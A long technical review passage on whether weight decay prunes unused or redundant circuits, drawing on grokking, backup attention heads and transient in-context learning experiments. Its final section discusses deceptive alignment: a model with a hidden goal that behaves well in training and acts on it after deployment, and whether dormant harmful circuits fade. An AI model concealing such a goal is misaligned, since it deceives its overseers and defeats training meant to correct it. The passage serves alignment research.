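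That other work affects whether training should remove the head. A head that suppresses a prediction can't substitute for one that promotes it, and suppression may itself be useful. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The four backups that resemble name movers are more likely to be true duplicates. Even they may be needed for other kinds of text, since the experiments with names cover only a tiny part of what the model learned to predict. If deleting a head raised the loss on other text, training would favor keeping it, even if it was redundant on these sentences.

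Under the efficiency account, a less efficient circuit can sometimes remain with a smaller role in the computation, so a few true duplicates could also survive. Dropout during training would be another reason for spare heads to remain. The studies of GPT-2 small all examined a finished model, so they can't show whether its backups were growing, stable or slowly shrinking when training stopped.

The survival of a perfectly dormant backup would be harder to explain. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can match an irrelevant one on every measurement of that component alone in the intact model, including the output's sensitivity to it. The loss gradient depends on that sensitivity, so if the backup were dormant on all training inputs, the gradient would not counteract weight decay on its weights.

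## Would a circuit that no training input uses be removed as well?

A backup head that stayed dormant on all training text would be an unused circuit, as would the multiplication circuit of a network that had learned both sums and products but was now being trained only on sums. The grokking experiments don't test either case, because the memorizing circuit is active on the training pairs. The efficiency model implies an answer, but only with a small step beyond the published theorem.

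### Doing nothing as the cheapest substitute

In the model of Varma and colleagues, training minimizes the training loss plus a penalty on each circuit's weight norm. Suppose that circuit u adds nothing to the logits on any training input. Changing its weight w then has no effect on the training loss, and only one term of the total depends on it:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,w_u^{2/\kappa}\,P_u^2.$$

This term is zero when the weight is zero and grows with the weight for every positive κ, so the best weight for an unused circuit is exactly zero.

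By contrast, when κ is below 2, Theorem D.4 predicts that a less efficient duplicate keeps doing a small share of the work. A remnant of an unused circuit would do no work on the training data, so the model predicts that an unused circuit is removed more completely than a duplicate.

This is an inference from the model, since the theorem covers only circuits with identical training logits. It also requires changing the definition of a circuit's norm, P. Varma and colleagues compare norms at a standard logit size, but an unused circuit produces no logits on the training data, so its P would have to be defined using inputs that do activate it. As long as P is above zero, the best weight for the circuit is still zero.

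The substitution reading leads to the same prediction if "substitute" is defined broadly enough to include zero weights. On the training inputs, the unused circuit contributes zero to every logit, and zero weights do the same with the smallest possible norm. The two readings make different predictions about unused circuits only if a substitute has to be a working circuit.

A related result is already published. *Grokking Can Be Steered* considers the directions in which a small change to the weights leaves every training logit unchanged. The loss gradient has no component along these directions, so only weight decay acts there. If θ₀ is the part of the weights that lies along them, then

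$$\frac{d\theta_0}{dt} = -\lambda\theta_0, \qquad \theta_0(t) = e^{-\lambda t}\,\theta_0(0).$$

The proof treats training as continuous, assumes that the set of directions stays fixed, and leaves out Adam's rescaling. It also concerns directions at one setting of the weights, whereas a circuit may lie along many directions and may change during training.

Research on continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another, reaches a similar conclusion. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proves that if a new task activates none of an old task's features, training on the new task produces no gradient for those features. The paper calls this the best case for avoiding forgetting, but adds that weight decay makes inactive features fade. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) proposes a rule, which it labels heuristic, that a circuit survives only if the curvature of the loss along it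 exceeds the strength of the decay. The training loss is flat along an unused circuit, so the curvature is zero and, by this rule, any amount of decay would remove the circuit.

Pope (2022) gave an informal version of the argument in *Hypothesis*, before most of these experiments. He suggested that each training example reinforces the circuits that answer it, while training on the other examples degrades them. A circuit that answers only one example would then lose out to a more general one, and a circuit that answers none would receive no reinforcement. Pope had not tested the idea. In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the efficiency paper, wrote that weight decay "often doesn't change circuits when the rest of the gradients are zero".

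Shah's objection concerns a network whose gradients have all vanished. Every weight then shrinks at the same rate, and in a simple network without bias terms the highest logit stays the highest. In a network that is still training on sums, the gradient keeps the addition circuit at its working size while the multiplication circuit shrinks. The objection therefore applies less well when an unused circuit sits beside a used one.

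### What 8,000 epochs of decay would have done

With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, the fraction of a weight left after n AdamW steps without a gradient is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}.$$

The weight therefore shrinks to about 37 percent (1/e) of its size every 1/(ηλ) steps. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, this took 1/(0.001 × 1) = 1,000 steps, which was also 1,000 epochs because they computed each gradient on the whole training set.

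A circuit's output shrinks faster than its weights if the signal passes through several layers. The fractions for two layers in a row are as follows.

| Epochs without a gradient | Weight remaining | Output remaining after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 4,000 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 8,000 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

In that run, the network had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. If the memorizing circuit had received no gradient from then on, a stored answer that had once added 20 to a wrong logit would have added less than 0.01 by epoch 5,400. Test loss should then have fallen by that epoch, or as soon as the rotation circuit could give the right answers. But it stayed flat until about epoch 9,400, even though the rotation circuit could already answer test pairs when the researchers removed everything else from the logits.

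The loss gradient must therefore have been supporting the memorizing weights for much of those 8,000 epochs. The training inputs did use the memorizing circuit, which was needed at first and later became redundant. Its eventual removal is evidence about what happens to a circuit when another takes over its function, but not about what happens to a circuit that no training input uses.

The interval was longer in the permutation network of Chughtai and colleagues, where test loss stayed flat for about 37,000 epochs after the main part of the general solution emerged. At the same learning rate and decay coefficient, a weight that received no gradient would have shrunk to less than a quadrillionth of its size in that time. The interference with test answers lasted throughout, so the gradient must have been maintaining the weights that caused it.

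The final phase may have been closer to simple decay. In the main addition run, cleanup took about 4,600 epochs, long enough for a weight with no gradient to shrink to 1 percent of its original size. The gradient may have largely stopped maintaining the memorizing weights by then. If so, it stopped because the rotation circuit was already producing the right answers, so this would still be a case of one circuit replacing another.

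This argument shows that the memorizing weights received a gradient, but not that they received it because they stored answers. If the rotation circuit used some of the same weights, its gradient could have preserved them, along with the interference they caused.

### Circuits that share weights

Weight decay acts on individual weights, so it can remove an unused circuit cleanly only if nothing else uses that circuit's weights. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on several operations at once, including addition and multiplication modulo 97. The operations had separate output layers but shared the rest of the network. The output layers' weights stayed almost perpendicular to one another, so the layers used different directions in the shared values.

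If training continued on addition alone, the multiplication output layer would have no gradient and should decay. The shared layers would still receive a gradient from addition. Multiplication would probably stop working, but much of the computation behind it might survive in the shared layers, and the network might relearn multiplication quickly with a new output layer. Xu did not drop an operation from training, so this is a prediction.

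The gradients show how much training on one task might affect the other's weights. With a decay coefficient of 1, Xu found a cosine similarity of 0.24 to 0.38 between the gradients of different tasks, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for two batches from the same task. Training on addition could therefore have helped maintain some of what multiplication needed. With a coefficient of 0.5, the similarity between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18, so training on one task could also have interfered with the other.

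A shared circuit can therefore disappear even without weight decay, because training on the remaining task can overwrite it, as in ordinary forgetting. To attribute the disappearance to disuse, an experimenter would have to compare how much of the circuit is lost in otherwise identical networks trained with and without weight decay.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of removal in such a network. Xu reports that scaling the weights up or down by only 5 percent, deleting small weights, or replacing each layer with a simpler approximation destroyed performance. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay coefficient of 1, a weight without a gradient shrinks by 5 percent in about 51 steps, so a skill could fail long before weight decay had removed the weights that produce it. By the functional standard of pruning, a circuit that still affected the logits would not have been removed, even if its answers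 were wrong.

### What else has to hold

Even a circuit with its own weights will decay only if weight decay applies to them. According to *Grokking Can Be Steered*, most current training code applies it only to weight matrices, which exempts parameters such as the adjustable gains in normalization layers. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes methods that use different decay strengths for different layers or modules, and proposes one that adjusts the strength during training. The proposal is motivated by the fact that uniform decay shrinks every weight regardless of its importance.

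Normalization layers complicate the answer further because they rescale the values that pass through them, so a circuit's effect can stay the same however small its weights become.

The circuit must also have no effect on the training outputs, even after a small change to its weights. A neuron whose outgoing weights are zero has no effect on the outputs, but those weights can still receive a gradient because changing them would change the logits. The clearest case of an unused component is a neuron that sets negative inputs to zero and receives a negative input on every training example. Its output is zero on all of them, and neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights receive a gradient.

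Such a neuron can become active again. If decay shrinks its incoming weights and bias by the same factor, its input stays negative, so decay alone will not activate it. But the earlier layers keep changing as the network trains, and if they make the neuron's input positive on even one training example, the neuron will receive a gradient again.

AdamW makes the requirement of no effect stricter than it may seem, because even a very small gradient can sustain a weight if it is steady. If the gradient has size g and ε is the small constant in AdamW's denominator, the update and the decay balance when the weight's size is

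$$|w| = \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{g}{g+\epsilon}.$$

With λ = 1 and the common setting ε = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ can hold a weight at 0.99. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ can hold it at 0.5, and one of 10⁻¹⁰ at only about 0.01. A circuit with a barely measurable effect on the training loss can therefore survive strong weight decay if its gradient always points the same way.

Finally, training has to last long enough. When the learning rate changes during training, the fraction of the weight left after n steps is about

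$$\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{n}\eta_t\Big).$$

Weight decay slows as the learning rate falls. At PyTorch's default decay coefficient and a constant learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient would still have about 90 percent of its original value after 10,000 steps. Language models train with different settings, so they need a separate calculation.

In Xu's networks, the delay before grokking closely followed the decay time. With two operations, the average time until the network could add correctly rose from about 13,300 steps at a decay coefficient of 1 to 98,000 steps at 0.1. The delay was between 8 and 13 decay times at all five coefficients above zero. The better explanation is that decay also sets how fast one circuit replaces another. Simple fading of the memorizing circuit explains the delay less well, because a weight without a gradient would have shrunk to 0.03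 percent or less of its starting size after eight decay times.

### Nearly unused neurons

The most direct measurements come from *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Its main experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, trained on 60 percent of the addition table modulo 31, or about 577 pairs. After grokking, about 84 neurons in the first hidden layer were "nearly unused", meaning that their outgoing weights were less than a tenth of the layer's average. With these neurons deleted, the network still answered 99.6 percent of test pairs correctly.

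This definition describes how the neurons ended up, not whether disuse caused them to shrink. To test this, the researchers changed how much gradient each neuron received. In one experiment, they set how unequal the gradients were and assigned the large and small ones to neurons at random, once per run. The outgoing weights ended up about as unequal as the imposed gradients. When they reassigned the gradients at every step, so that no neuron was short of gradient for long, the outgoing weights ended up almost equal. A persistent shortage of gradient was therefore enough to weaken a neuron, whatever it had been doing before.

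Another experiment separated the effect of the gradient from that of the decay.

| Gradient on each neuron | Decay on each neuron | Nearly unused neurons, out of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal, as usual | Uniform | 84 |
| Made equal | Uniform | 0 |
| Unequal, as usual | Weaker where the gradient is weaker | 0 |
| Made equal | Rescaled along with the gradient | 92 |

Neurons shrank when their gradient was small relative to the weight decay acting on them. Increasing the gradient or reducing the decay could prevent the shrinkage, but scaling both by the same factor could not. This is good evidence for the mechanism that would remove an unused circuit, which is the extreme case because it receives no gradient.

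The neurons themselves were probably redundant at first. The network had fitted the training pairs by epoch 100, when its outgoing weights were almost equal in size, so most of the neurons probably helped to memorize. The weights had become unequal by epochs 1,250 to 1,500, when test accuracy reached 95 percent, and their distribution changed little over the rest of the 20,000 epochs. The weak neurons lost their influence while the general rule was forming, so they were not finished circuits that had stopped receiving relevant inputs.

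These networks also used the older form of weight decay, which Adam rescales together with the loss gradient. When a weight has no loss gradient, Adam turns even a tiny decay term into a full-sized step toward zero, so the weight shrinks much faster than it would with AdamW. Once older gradients have faded from Adam's running averages, a weight of 0.1 would take only about 100 steps to disappear at the study's learning rate of 0.001. With AdamW and the same learning rate and decay coefficient (both 0.001), it would take a million steps to shrink by a factor of e.

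The researchers summarized the spread of the outgoing weights as an effective number of neurons, which is 256 if all are equally strong. The trained networks had about 154 effective neurons with the study's usual form of Adam and about 233 with AdamW, which needed a decay coefficient of 1 to grok within 20,000 epochs. A transformer modeled on the one Nanda and colleagues used had about 489 out of 512. AdamW rescales the loss gradient separately from weight decay, so neurons with weak gradients can still receive large updates.

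A much wider transformer, with 4,096 neurons in the same layer, was an exception. Late in training, its gradients became so small that ε dominated AdamW's rescaling, and weak gradients no longer produced full-sized steps. The effective number of neurons was then only about 2,500, but reducing ε for the neurons with weak gradients raised it to about 4,000. So even under AdamW, a neuron can fade without its gradient being exactly zero.

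### Weight that the training outputs do not depend on

The same researchers tracked q, the norm of the weights along directions that left the training logits unchanged, as the network trained. For the modulus 31 network, the results depended on the decay coefficient as follows.

| Decay coefficient | q at epoch 300 | q at epoch 750 | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 0 of 5 |
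| 0.0001 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 25.0 | 13.4 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.001 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.003 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 5 of 5 |

This weight grew slightly without decay but shrank with it, and it was smaller at both epochs under stronger decay. Adam's rescaling again explains the speed. At a coefficient of 0.0001, q fell by 27 percent over 450 epochs, while AdamW with the same settings would have shrunk a weight with no gradient by less than 0.005 percent.

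In separate experiments, the researchers added an artificial push to the loss gradient. When the push kept the same random direction throughout training, q ended at about 52 and the network never generalized. When they drew a new random direction at every step, q ended at about 5 and the network grokked. So a steady push can preserve weight that the training outputs do not depend on, whereas pushes of the same relative size largely cancel out when their direction keeps changing.

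These measurements support the theory's main claim that weight decay removes weight where doing so does not raise the training loss. But q does not identify a circuit, because the same directions include ones that move weight between duplicates. The measure is also local, and the directions change as the network trains. In the standard runs, q was still about 5.9 after 15,000 epochs, although the simplified theory predicts that it approaches zero.

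The weak neurons could also recover. When the researchers equalized the gradients after grokking, the outgoing weights became nearly equal within 300 epochs. Training had reduced the weak neurons' contribution to addition, but they still helped the network learn subtraction. The addition network took about 650 epochs to reach 90 percent test accuracy on subtraction, compared with 1,200 when the researchers had first deleted the weak neurons.

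### A skill that disappears from the training data

To test whether training removes an unused circuit, researchers could teach a network two separate skills, then remove every example of one from the training data and track that skill's circuit with and without weight decay. None of these studies did this, and a brief search found no other study that did.

The subtraction experiment comes close to testing this, but its inputs contained only two numbers and no sign for the operation. The network had to give different answers to inputs it had previously added, so training on them worked against the old circuit. Ungrokking doesn't isolate the effect of disuse either, because the remaining training pairs still activate the rotation circuit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* describes a best case in which the old features are inactive and nothing in the new data works against them. It predicts that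 these features will last without weight decay and fade with it, but the evidence so far is about weak neurons and directions in the weights, not a complete circuit that the training inputs no longer use.

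## Do displaced circuits disappear without weight decay?

Without weight decay, a separate circuit that no training input uses would stay unchanged. A redundant circuit still receives a gradient, so it might fade anyway. We can check this in networks trained with no decay or with another method in its place.

### Taking decay out of the addition network

When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, it memorized the training pairs but did not grok. Its excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. The memorizing circuit survived, but it had no replacement, so this control can't show whether removing a duplicated circuit requires weight decay.

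Nanda and colleagues also replaced weight decay with either an L1 penalty or dropout, running each setting three times. The L1 penalty, which Pearce and colleagues used on their parity task, pulls weights toward zero at a constant rate. None of the addition networks trained with it grokked at any of three penalty strengths. With dropout, every network that dropped 20 or 50 percent of its neurons at each step grokked. Nanda and colleagues suspect that dropout and weight decay both spread a computation over many neurons, as the rotation method requires, while an L1 penalty concentrates it in a few. The parity network did grok with an L1 penalty, but a sparse solution suited its task.

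Grokking under dropout doesn't show that the memorizing circuit disappeared. Nanda and colleagues plotted training and test loss for these runs, which don't separate the memorizing circuit from the rotation circuit. In the finished networks, the rotation method explained 71 to 74 percent of the variation in the logits with 20 percent dropout and 86 to 89 percent with 50 percent dropout, compared with 95 percent in the main network. The unexplained variation could come from leftover memorization or from a less exact rotation circuit. In one network trained with weight decay, the method explained only 64 percent of the variation, yet test loss was almost zero.

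### Generalizing while the weights grow

Power and colleagues' division network generalized without weight decay, so the lack of weight decay alone doesn't explain why the addition network failed. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures to rounding errors.

A network that fits its training data can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its logits, and updates to the output layers soon did mostly that in the networks Prieto and colleagues studied. But in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so a wrong answer stops contributing to the softmax sum once its logit is about 16 below the correct answer's. When no wrong answer contributes, the computed loss and the gradient on the correct answer's logit are both exactly zero, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse.

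Networks with two hidden layers, trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, collapsed before test accuracy had improved at all when they were trained on 40 percent of the pairs. With more data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. Collapse happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. Manually setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped a generalizing network in much the same way.

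To avoid collapse, they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

If the correct logit is 20 and the other 112 are 0, the ordinary softmax gives the correct answer a probability of almost exactly 1, while this version gives it 21/133, or about 16 percent. The loss is still 1.85, so the network can keep learning. With this change, networks grokked without any regularization on modular addition, sparse parity and a small set of handwritten digits, while their weight norms rose substantially. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm.

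It is less clear whether the memorizing circuit disappeared. In a finished addition network, Prieto and colleagues found output weights concentrated in a few frequencies, as in networks trained with decay. They call these results "very superficial" but suggest that such structure can emerge without a cleanup driven by weight decay. However, concentration is relative. Suppose the memorizing circuit adds 10 to a wrong answer on some test pair, while the generalizing circuit's contribution to the right answer grows from 5 to 50. The network now answers correctly and looks far more concentrated, but the memorizing circuit is as strong as before, so by the functional standard it has not been pruned.

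The loss gradient alone gives little reason to expect more than that, because it still slightly reinforces a redundant circuit and does not depend on test pairs. Measuring excluded loss throughout a run without weight decay would show whether the circuit shrinks anyway, but Prieto and colleagues do not report this.

Training can still favor efficient circuits without weight decay. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier proofs that certain simple networks, trained with exact arithmetic, keep increasing the correct answer's lead relative to the size of their weights. More efficient circuits should therefore gain a growing share of the network, but this could take an extremely long time. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy and plain gradient descent would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps without decay.

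Prieto and colleagues also designed an optimizer that discards the part of the gradient parallel to the weights. It generalized quickly without a separate memorization phase, even with the decay coefficient at zero. But if g is the gradient and θ the list of weights, its update can be rewritten as

$$\theta \leftarrow \Big(1 + \eta\,\frac{\theta\cdot g}{\theta\cdot\theta}\Big)\theta - \eta g.$$

When larger weights would lower the loss, θ·g is negative, and the factor in parentheses is below 1. The optimizer then shrinks every weight by the same fraction, as weight decay does, but adjusts that fraction at each step to keep the norm nearly constant. The optimizer's success is therefore weak evidence about training without weight decay. The networks with the modified softmax are a cleaner test because their norms were free to grow.

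### Loss spikes that raise test accuracy

Networks can also grok without weight decay through sudden disruptions in training. In 2022, Thilak and colleagues described a cycle they named the slingshot mechanism. Late in training with an optimizer such as Adam, the norm of the last layer's weights grows rapidly, the training loss spikes, and the network recovers. Test accuracy can improve during this cycle.

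Liu and colleagues attribute the spikes to the same rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on the logits for an example add up to zero. When the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero, small gradients on the wrong answers remain, and their sum pushes the average output weight steadily in one direction. This drift shifts the values entering the last layer, and that shift strengthens the drift, so both grow exponentially. Eventually the correct answer's lead shrinks on some examples, and its gradient no longer rounds to zero.

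Adam then makes updates that are too large, because after a long period of small gradients, the running average by which it divides each gradient is tiny. Typical updates to the last layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, enough to make the network's predictions almost random. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes. So did forcing the gradients to sum to zero, which is good evidence for the proposed cause.

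On division modulo 97 with no weight decay, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100 percent after 500,000 steps. Similar spikes may have helped in Power and colleagues' run on the same task.

Researchers don't yet know why a spike should favor the general rule. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it acts as a hidden form of regularization. Liu and colleagues suggest that it moves the network away from its current solution, and training resumes from there. If so, large updates could overwrite the memorizing circuit, and training would then build something different. The weight norm stayed fairly stable after the spikes, which doesn't look like the steady shrinking of ordinary cleanup. But the evidence linking spikes to generalization is test accuracy, which can't distinguish a circuit that training has overwritten from one that a stronger circuit outweighs.

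Slingshots are not needed when there is weight decay. Many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without them.

### Generalization that does not last

A network that generalizes without weight decay may later lose some of that ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on a subset of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for about ten million steps. Without weight decay, test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They describe the fall as a return to chance, but guessing among ten digits would give only 10 percent accuracy, so the network still generalized to some extent.

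The late drop in accuracy was not ungrokking, because the training set never shrank. Prakash and Martin also point out that Varma and colleagues' explanation of ungrokking depends on weight decay, and this network was trained without it. Adding weight decay made the drop smaller.

Prakash and Martin looked for the cause of the drop in accuracy by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement, so the result should look like a matrix of random numbers. As accuracy fell, the shuffled layers increasingly contained patterns much stronger than random numbers would produce. These patterns must come from the values of the weights, for example from a few extremely large ones. Prakash and Martin link some of them to the memorization of particular training images. Weight decay shrinks the largest weights most, which may be why it reduced these anomalies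 and the loss of accuracy.

A fall in test accuracy does not show that the generalizing computation is gone, because growing memorized components could be interfering with it. Networks can also stop generalizing with weight decay, as several of Verma's addition networks did at ordinary decay strengths.

### A skill that fades without decay

Better evidence of displacement without weight decay comes from in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labeled images, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its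 label. But each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels.

To separate the two strategies, the researchers tested the network on inputs in which two characters were randomly labeled 0 and 1. Memorized labels don't help on this test, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy on the random-label test rose well above chance and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling and the network had no regularization. Meanwhile, accuracy from memorized labels slowly increased. Earlier work with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the random-label test had peaked, while Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps.

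This is roughly grokking in reverse, since stored answers replaced a flexible method. Both methods worked on every training input, so the flexible one was redundant, and it faded without weight decay.

Weight decay helped preserve in-context learning. Singh and colleagues added an L2 penalty, the older form of weight decay, to the loss. At moderate strengths, in-context learning no longer declined over the period they tested, while accuracy from memorized labels rose and then fell slightly. They infer that the in-context circuit has a smaller norm than the memorization circuit, which would explain why the penalty preserves it. However, they did not measure the two norms separately, and in-context learning still declined under a stronger penalty.

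The penalty's effect also depended on which parts of the network it covered. In-context learning lasted longer when the penalty covered only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as a store of memorized facts. It still faded when the penalty covered only the attention layers. Weight decay therefore seems to protect the in-context circuit by limiting the circuit that competes with it.

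Other results point to competition. In-context learning faded more slowly in networks with wider internal layers. When the researchers trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies, extra width consistently helped memorization but not in-context learning. The slower decline in wide networks was therefore probably due to less competition for space, not to a stronger in-context circuit. In-context learning also faded more gradually when there were more characters to memorize.

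### What happened to the displaced circuit

A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the effect in a transformer with only two attention layers. Each input had two labeled images and a third to label, drawn from a set of 12,800 characters.

Early in training, the first layer passed information about each image to the label after it. The second layer found the label whose image matched the new one and copied it to the output. By the end of training, the network still copied a label from the input, but it chose the one it had learned to associate with the character. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network's output changed to match early in training but not later. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

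The skill disappeared, but only part of its circuit changed, and training reused the rest. First-layer attention heads that had attended to the previous item began attending to their own position instead, while the second layer's function stayed nearly the same. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as they originally had, except for versions from the very start of training.

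That half still worked for the lost skill. The researchers took the second layer as it was at the end of training, froze it, and trained the rest of a network on data that required in-context learning. This network learned quickly, whereas a network trained from scratch got stuck for a long time. Testing only the skill would have made it seem that training had removed much more than it had.

Singh and colleagues also prevented the displacement by changing the data. In the original task, the matching image was usually a different drawing of the same character as the image the network had to label, which may have made the match less exact. When they made the two images identical, in-context learning, the faster strategy, was no longer at a disadvantage and persisted in both the small network and the 12-layer one.

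They summarize the competition in a small mathematical model, which can be written as

$$L = (\ell_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,\ell_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\,\|a\|^2\,\|d\|^2.$$

Each ℓ is the error of one strategy. Only the in-context strategy uses the weights a, only the memory strategy uses the weights d, and both use a shared set of weights. The constant μ is the disadvantage that remains for in-context learning no matter how well the network learns it, and α is the strength of the interference between a and d.

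Suppose the memory strategy has become perfect, so its error is zero. The first term of L is then zero whatever a is, and the gradient on a is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2\alpha\,\|d\|^2\,a.$$

This pulls a toward zero in proportion to its size, as weight decay would, but it acts only on the displaced strategy. If α is zero, there is no pull and a stays where it is. If μ is zero and in-context learning becomes perfect first, d shrinks instead, by the same argument.

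The model includes interference as an assumption, with no mechanism that produces it. In the transformer, a plausible source is that a first-layer head cannot give its full attention to both the previous item and its own position. The memorizing and generalizing circuits in modular addition may interfere in a similar way, but nobody has shown that the interference is strong enough for one circuit to remove the other without weight decay.

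Competition can therefore remove a redundant circuit when it interferes with a better one. It creates no pressure to remove a duplicate that interferes with nothing, or a separate circuit that no training input uses. Removing those would require weight decay or some other pressure on the weights. Weight decay can also change which of two competing circuits dominates, as it did with in-context learning.

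## Does the result carry over to large language models and dormant behavior?

Whether weight decay removes unused circuits in practice matters for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal behaves well during training and acts on that goal only after deployment. If training erodes unused circuits, a harmful behavior that stays inactive throughout training should fade, even if nobody has found it.

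### "Use it or lose it"

*Training Trace Priors*, an essay on an alignment forum, argues that a deceptive model needs circuits that determine when and how it misbehaves. Those circuits have to stay inactive during training, because a harmful output would raise the loss and training would correct it. The essay therefore treats circuits that rarely activate during training as suspicious, since few or no training examples have tested them.

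It proposes recording how often each part of a model switches on during training and penalizing parts that almost never change state. This penalty can also discourage useful circuits that are rarely active. For example, an image classifier might use separate circuits for cats and dogs, and if dogs are rare in the training data, the penalty discourages a separate dog circuit. A milder version requires only that each part switch on and off some minimum number of times.

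A commenter on the essay applied the disuse reading to safety, suggesting that ordinary weight decay might be a simpler solution. If a set of weights does nothing to reduce the loss, no gradient stops weight decay from shrinking it, which the commenter called "sort of a 'use it or lose it' type thing".

Weight decay would treat the dog circuit better than the essay's penalty does, because a circuit's survival depends on how much loss it prevents as well as how often it is active. Suppose a circuit has no substitute, is active on a fraction f of the training examples and prevents a loss of ℓ on each of them. The condition for deleting a circuit then becomes

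$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,N > f\,\ell,$$

where N is again the circuit's squared weight norm and α the strength of the decay. A circuit that prevents a loss of 5 on one example in 10,000 is worth as much as one that prevents a loss of 0.0005 on every example.

The commenter also mentioned the L1 penalty, but none of Nanda and colleagues' addition networks grokked when trained with one. A method that prunes more thoroughly can therefore also prevent a network from learning what it should.

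Weight decay acts on harmful and useful circuits alike. If a model had learned a safe response to a rare emergency and nothing in its later training triggered that response, the circuit behind it would fade just as a harmful one would.

### A hidden goal would be in use

Another forum comment applied the idea of a cleanup phase to a model's goals. Its example was a model that has the hidden goal of making paperclips and behaves well in training only because this will help it make paperclips later. Many other hidden goals would produce the same behavior, so weight decay should move the model toward whichever one takes the least weight to represent. Weight decay might even remove the hidden goal, if the model could behave just as well without one. But by the same argument, a model with the intended goal could drift toward a simpler approximation of it.

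The hidden goal differs from a dormant behavior because it helps produce the model's output on every training input. It therefore resembles the memorizing circuit more than an unused one. Whether it disappears should depend on whether some substitute produces the same outputs with a smaller weight norm.

Critics of the argument doubt that the substitute would have a smaller weight norm. A hidden goal could be built from concepts the model needs anyway, so that it adds very little to the norm. The goal that training rewards may also be complicated to represent. Varma and colleagues could compare the norms of memorizing and generalizing networks, but it is hard to see how to make the same comparison for two goals inside a language model.

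### Behavior that shares weights with useful work

The main reply to the "use it or lose it" suggestion was that the weights behind a hidden behavior may also contribute to useful computation. The loss gradient would then maintain those weights, and the hidden behavior would survive.

The commenter who had proposed weight decay agreed that a circuit of this kind would be more worrying than an idle one. It would be deceptive but also improve performance on the training task, and training might not find a harmless alternative that performed as well. The commenter hoped that good solutions tend to be connected through low-loss settings of the weights, in which case a route to a harmless solution may exist. Even if it does, training may not follow it quickly. One of the addition networks near the critical dataset size took millions of epochs to move to a better solution.

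Another reply in *Training Trace Priors* questions whether harmful behavior needs its own part of the network. A model trained only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 3 + 7, might later receive 10 + 2 and answer 12. Although the input is unlike anything in the training data, the model may be using the same algorithm as before, with no part of the network active for the first time. Harmful behavior could arise in the same way, when an algorithm that worked well in training is applied to a new kind of input.

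This reply is stronger given where an unused circuit would have to come from. The gradient cannot build a circuit that never affects a training output, and the random starting weights are very unlikely to contain an elaborate behavior. The circuit could be left over from an earlier stage of training that used it, as when researchers plant a behavior on purpose. Otherwise it would have to be a by-product of circuits that training built for some other reason, which the gradient would still maintain. Weight decay therefore offers the least protection against the hidden behaviors that seem most likely to arise on their own.

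### How language models differ from the addition network

Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of circuits, efficiency and learning speed to carry over to more realistic settings. But they point out that a language model needs many families of circuits that contribute different things, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these would vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define for these circuits, because no single one gets every training example right. A grammar circuit and an arithmetic circuit do different jobs, so comparing the norms they need makes little sense.

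Weight norm may not be the only factor that determines which circuits remain after training. Varma and colleagues mention that circuits can interfere with one another and that the internal values passing between layers have limited capacity. A circuit that needs little weight norm might still be displaced if it occupied capacity that other circuits needed. These pressures act on circuits that are active on training inputs, so they give no obvious reason for a fully dormant one to disappear.

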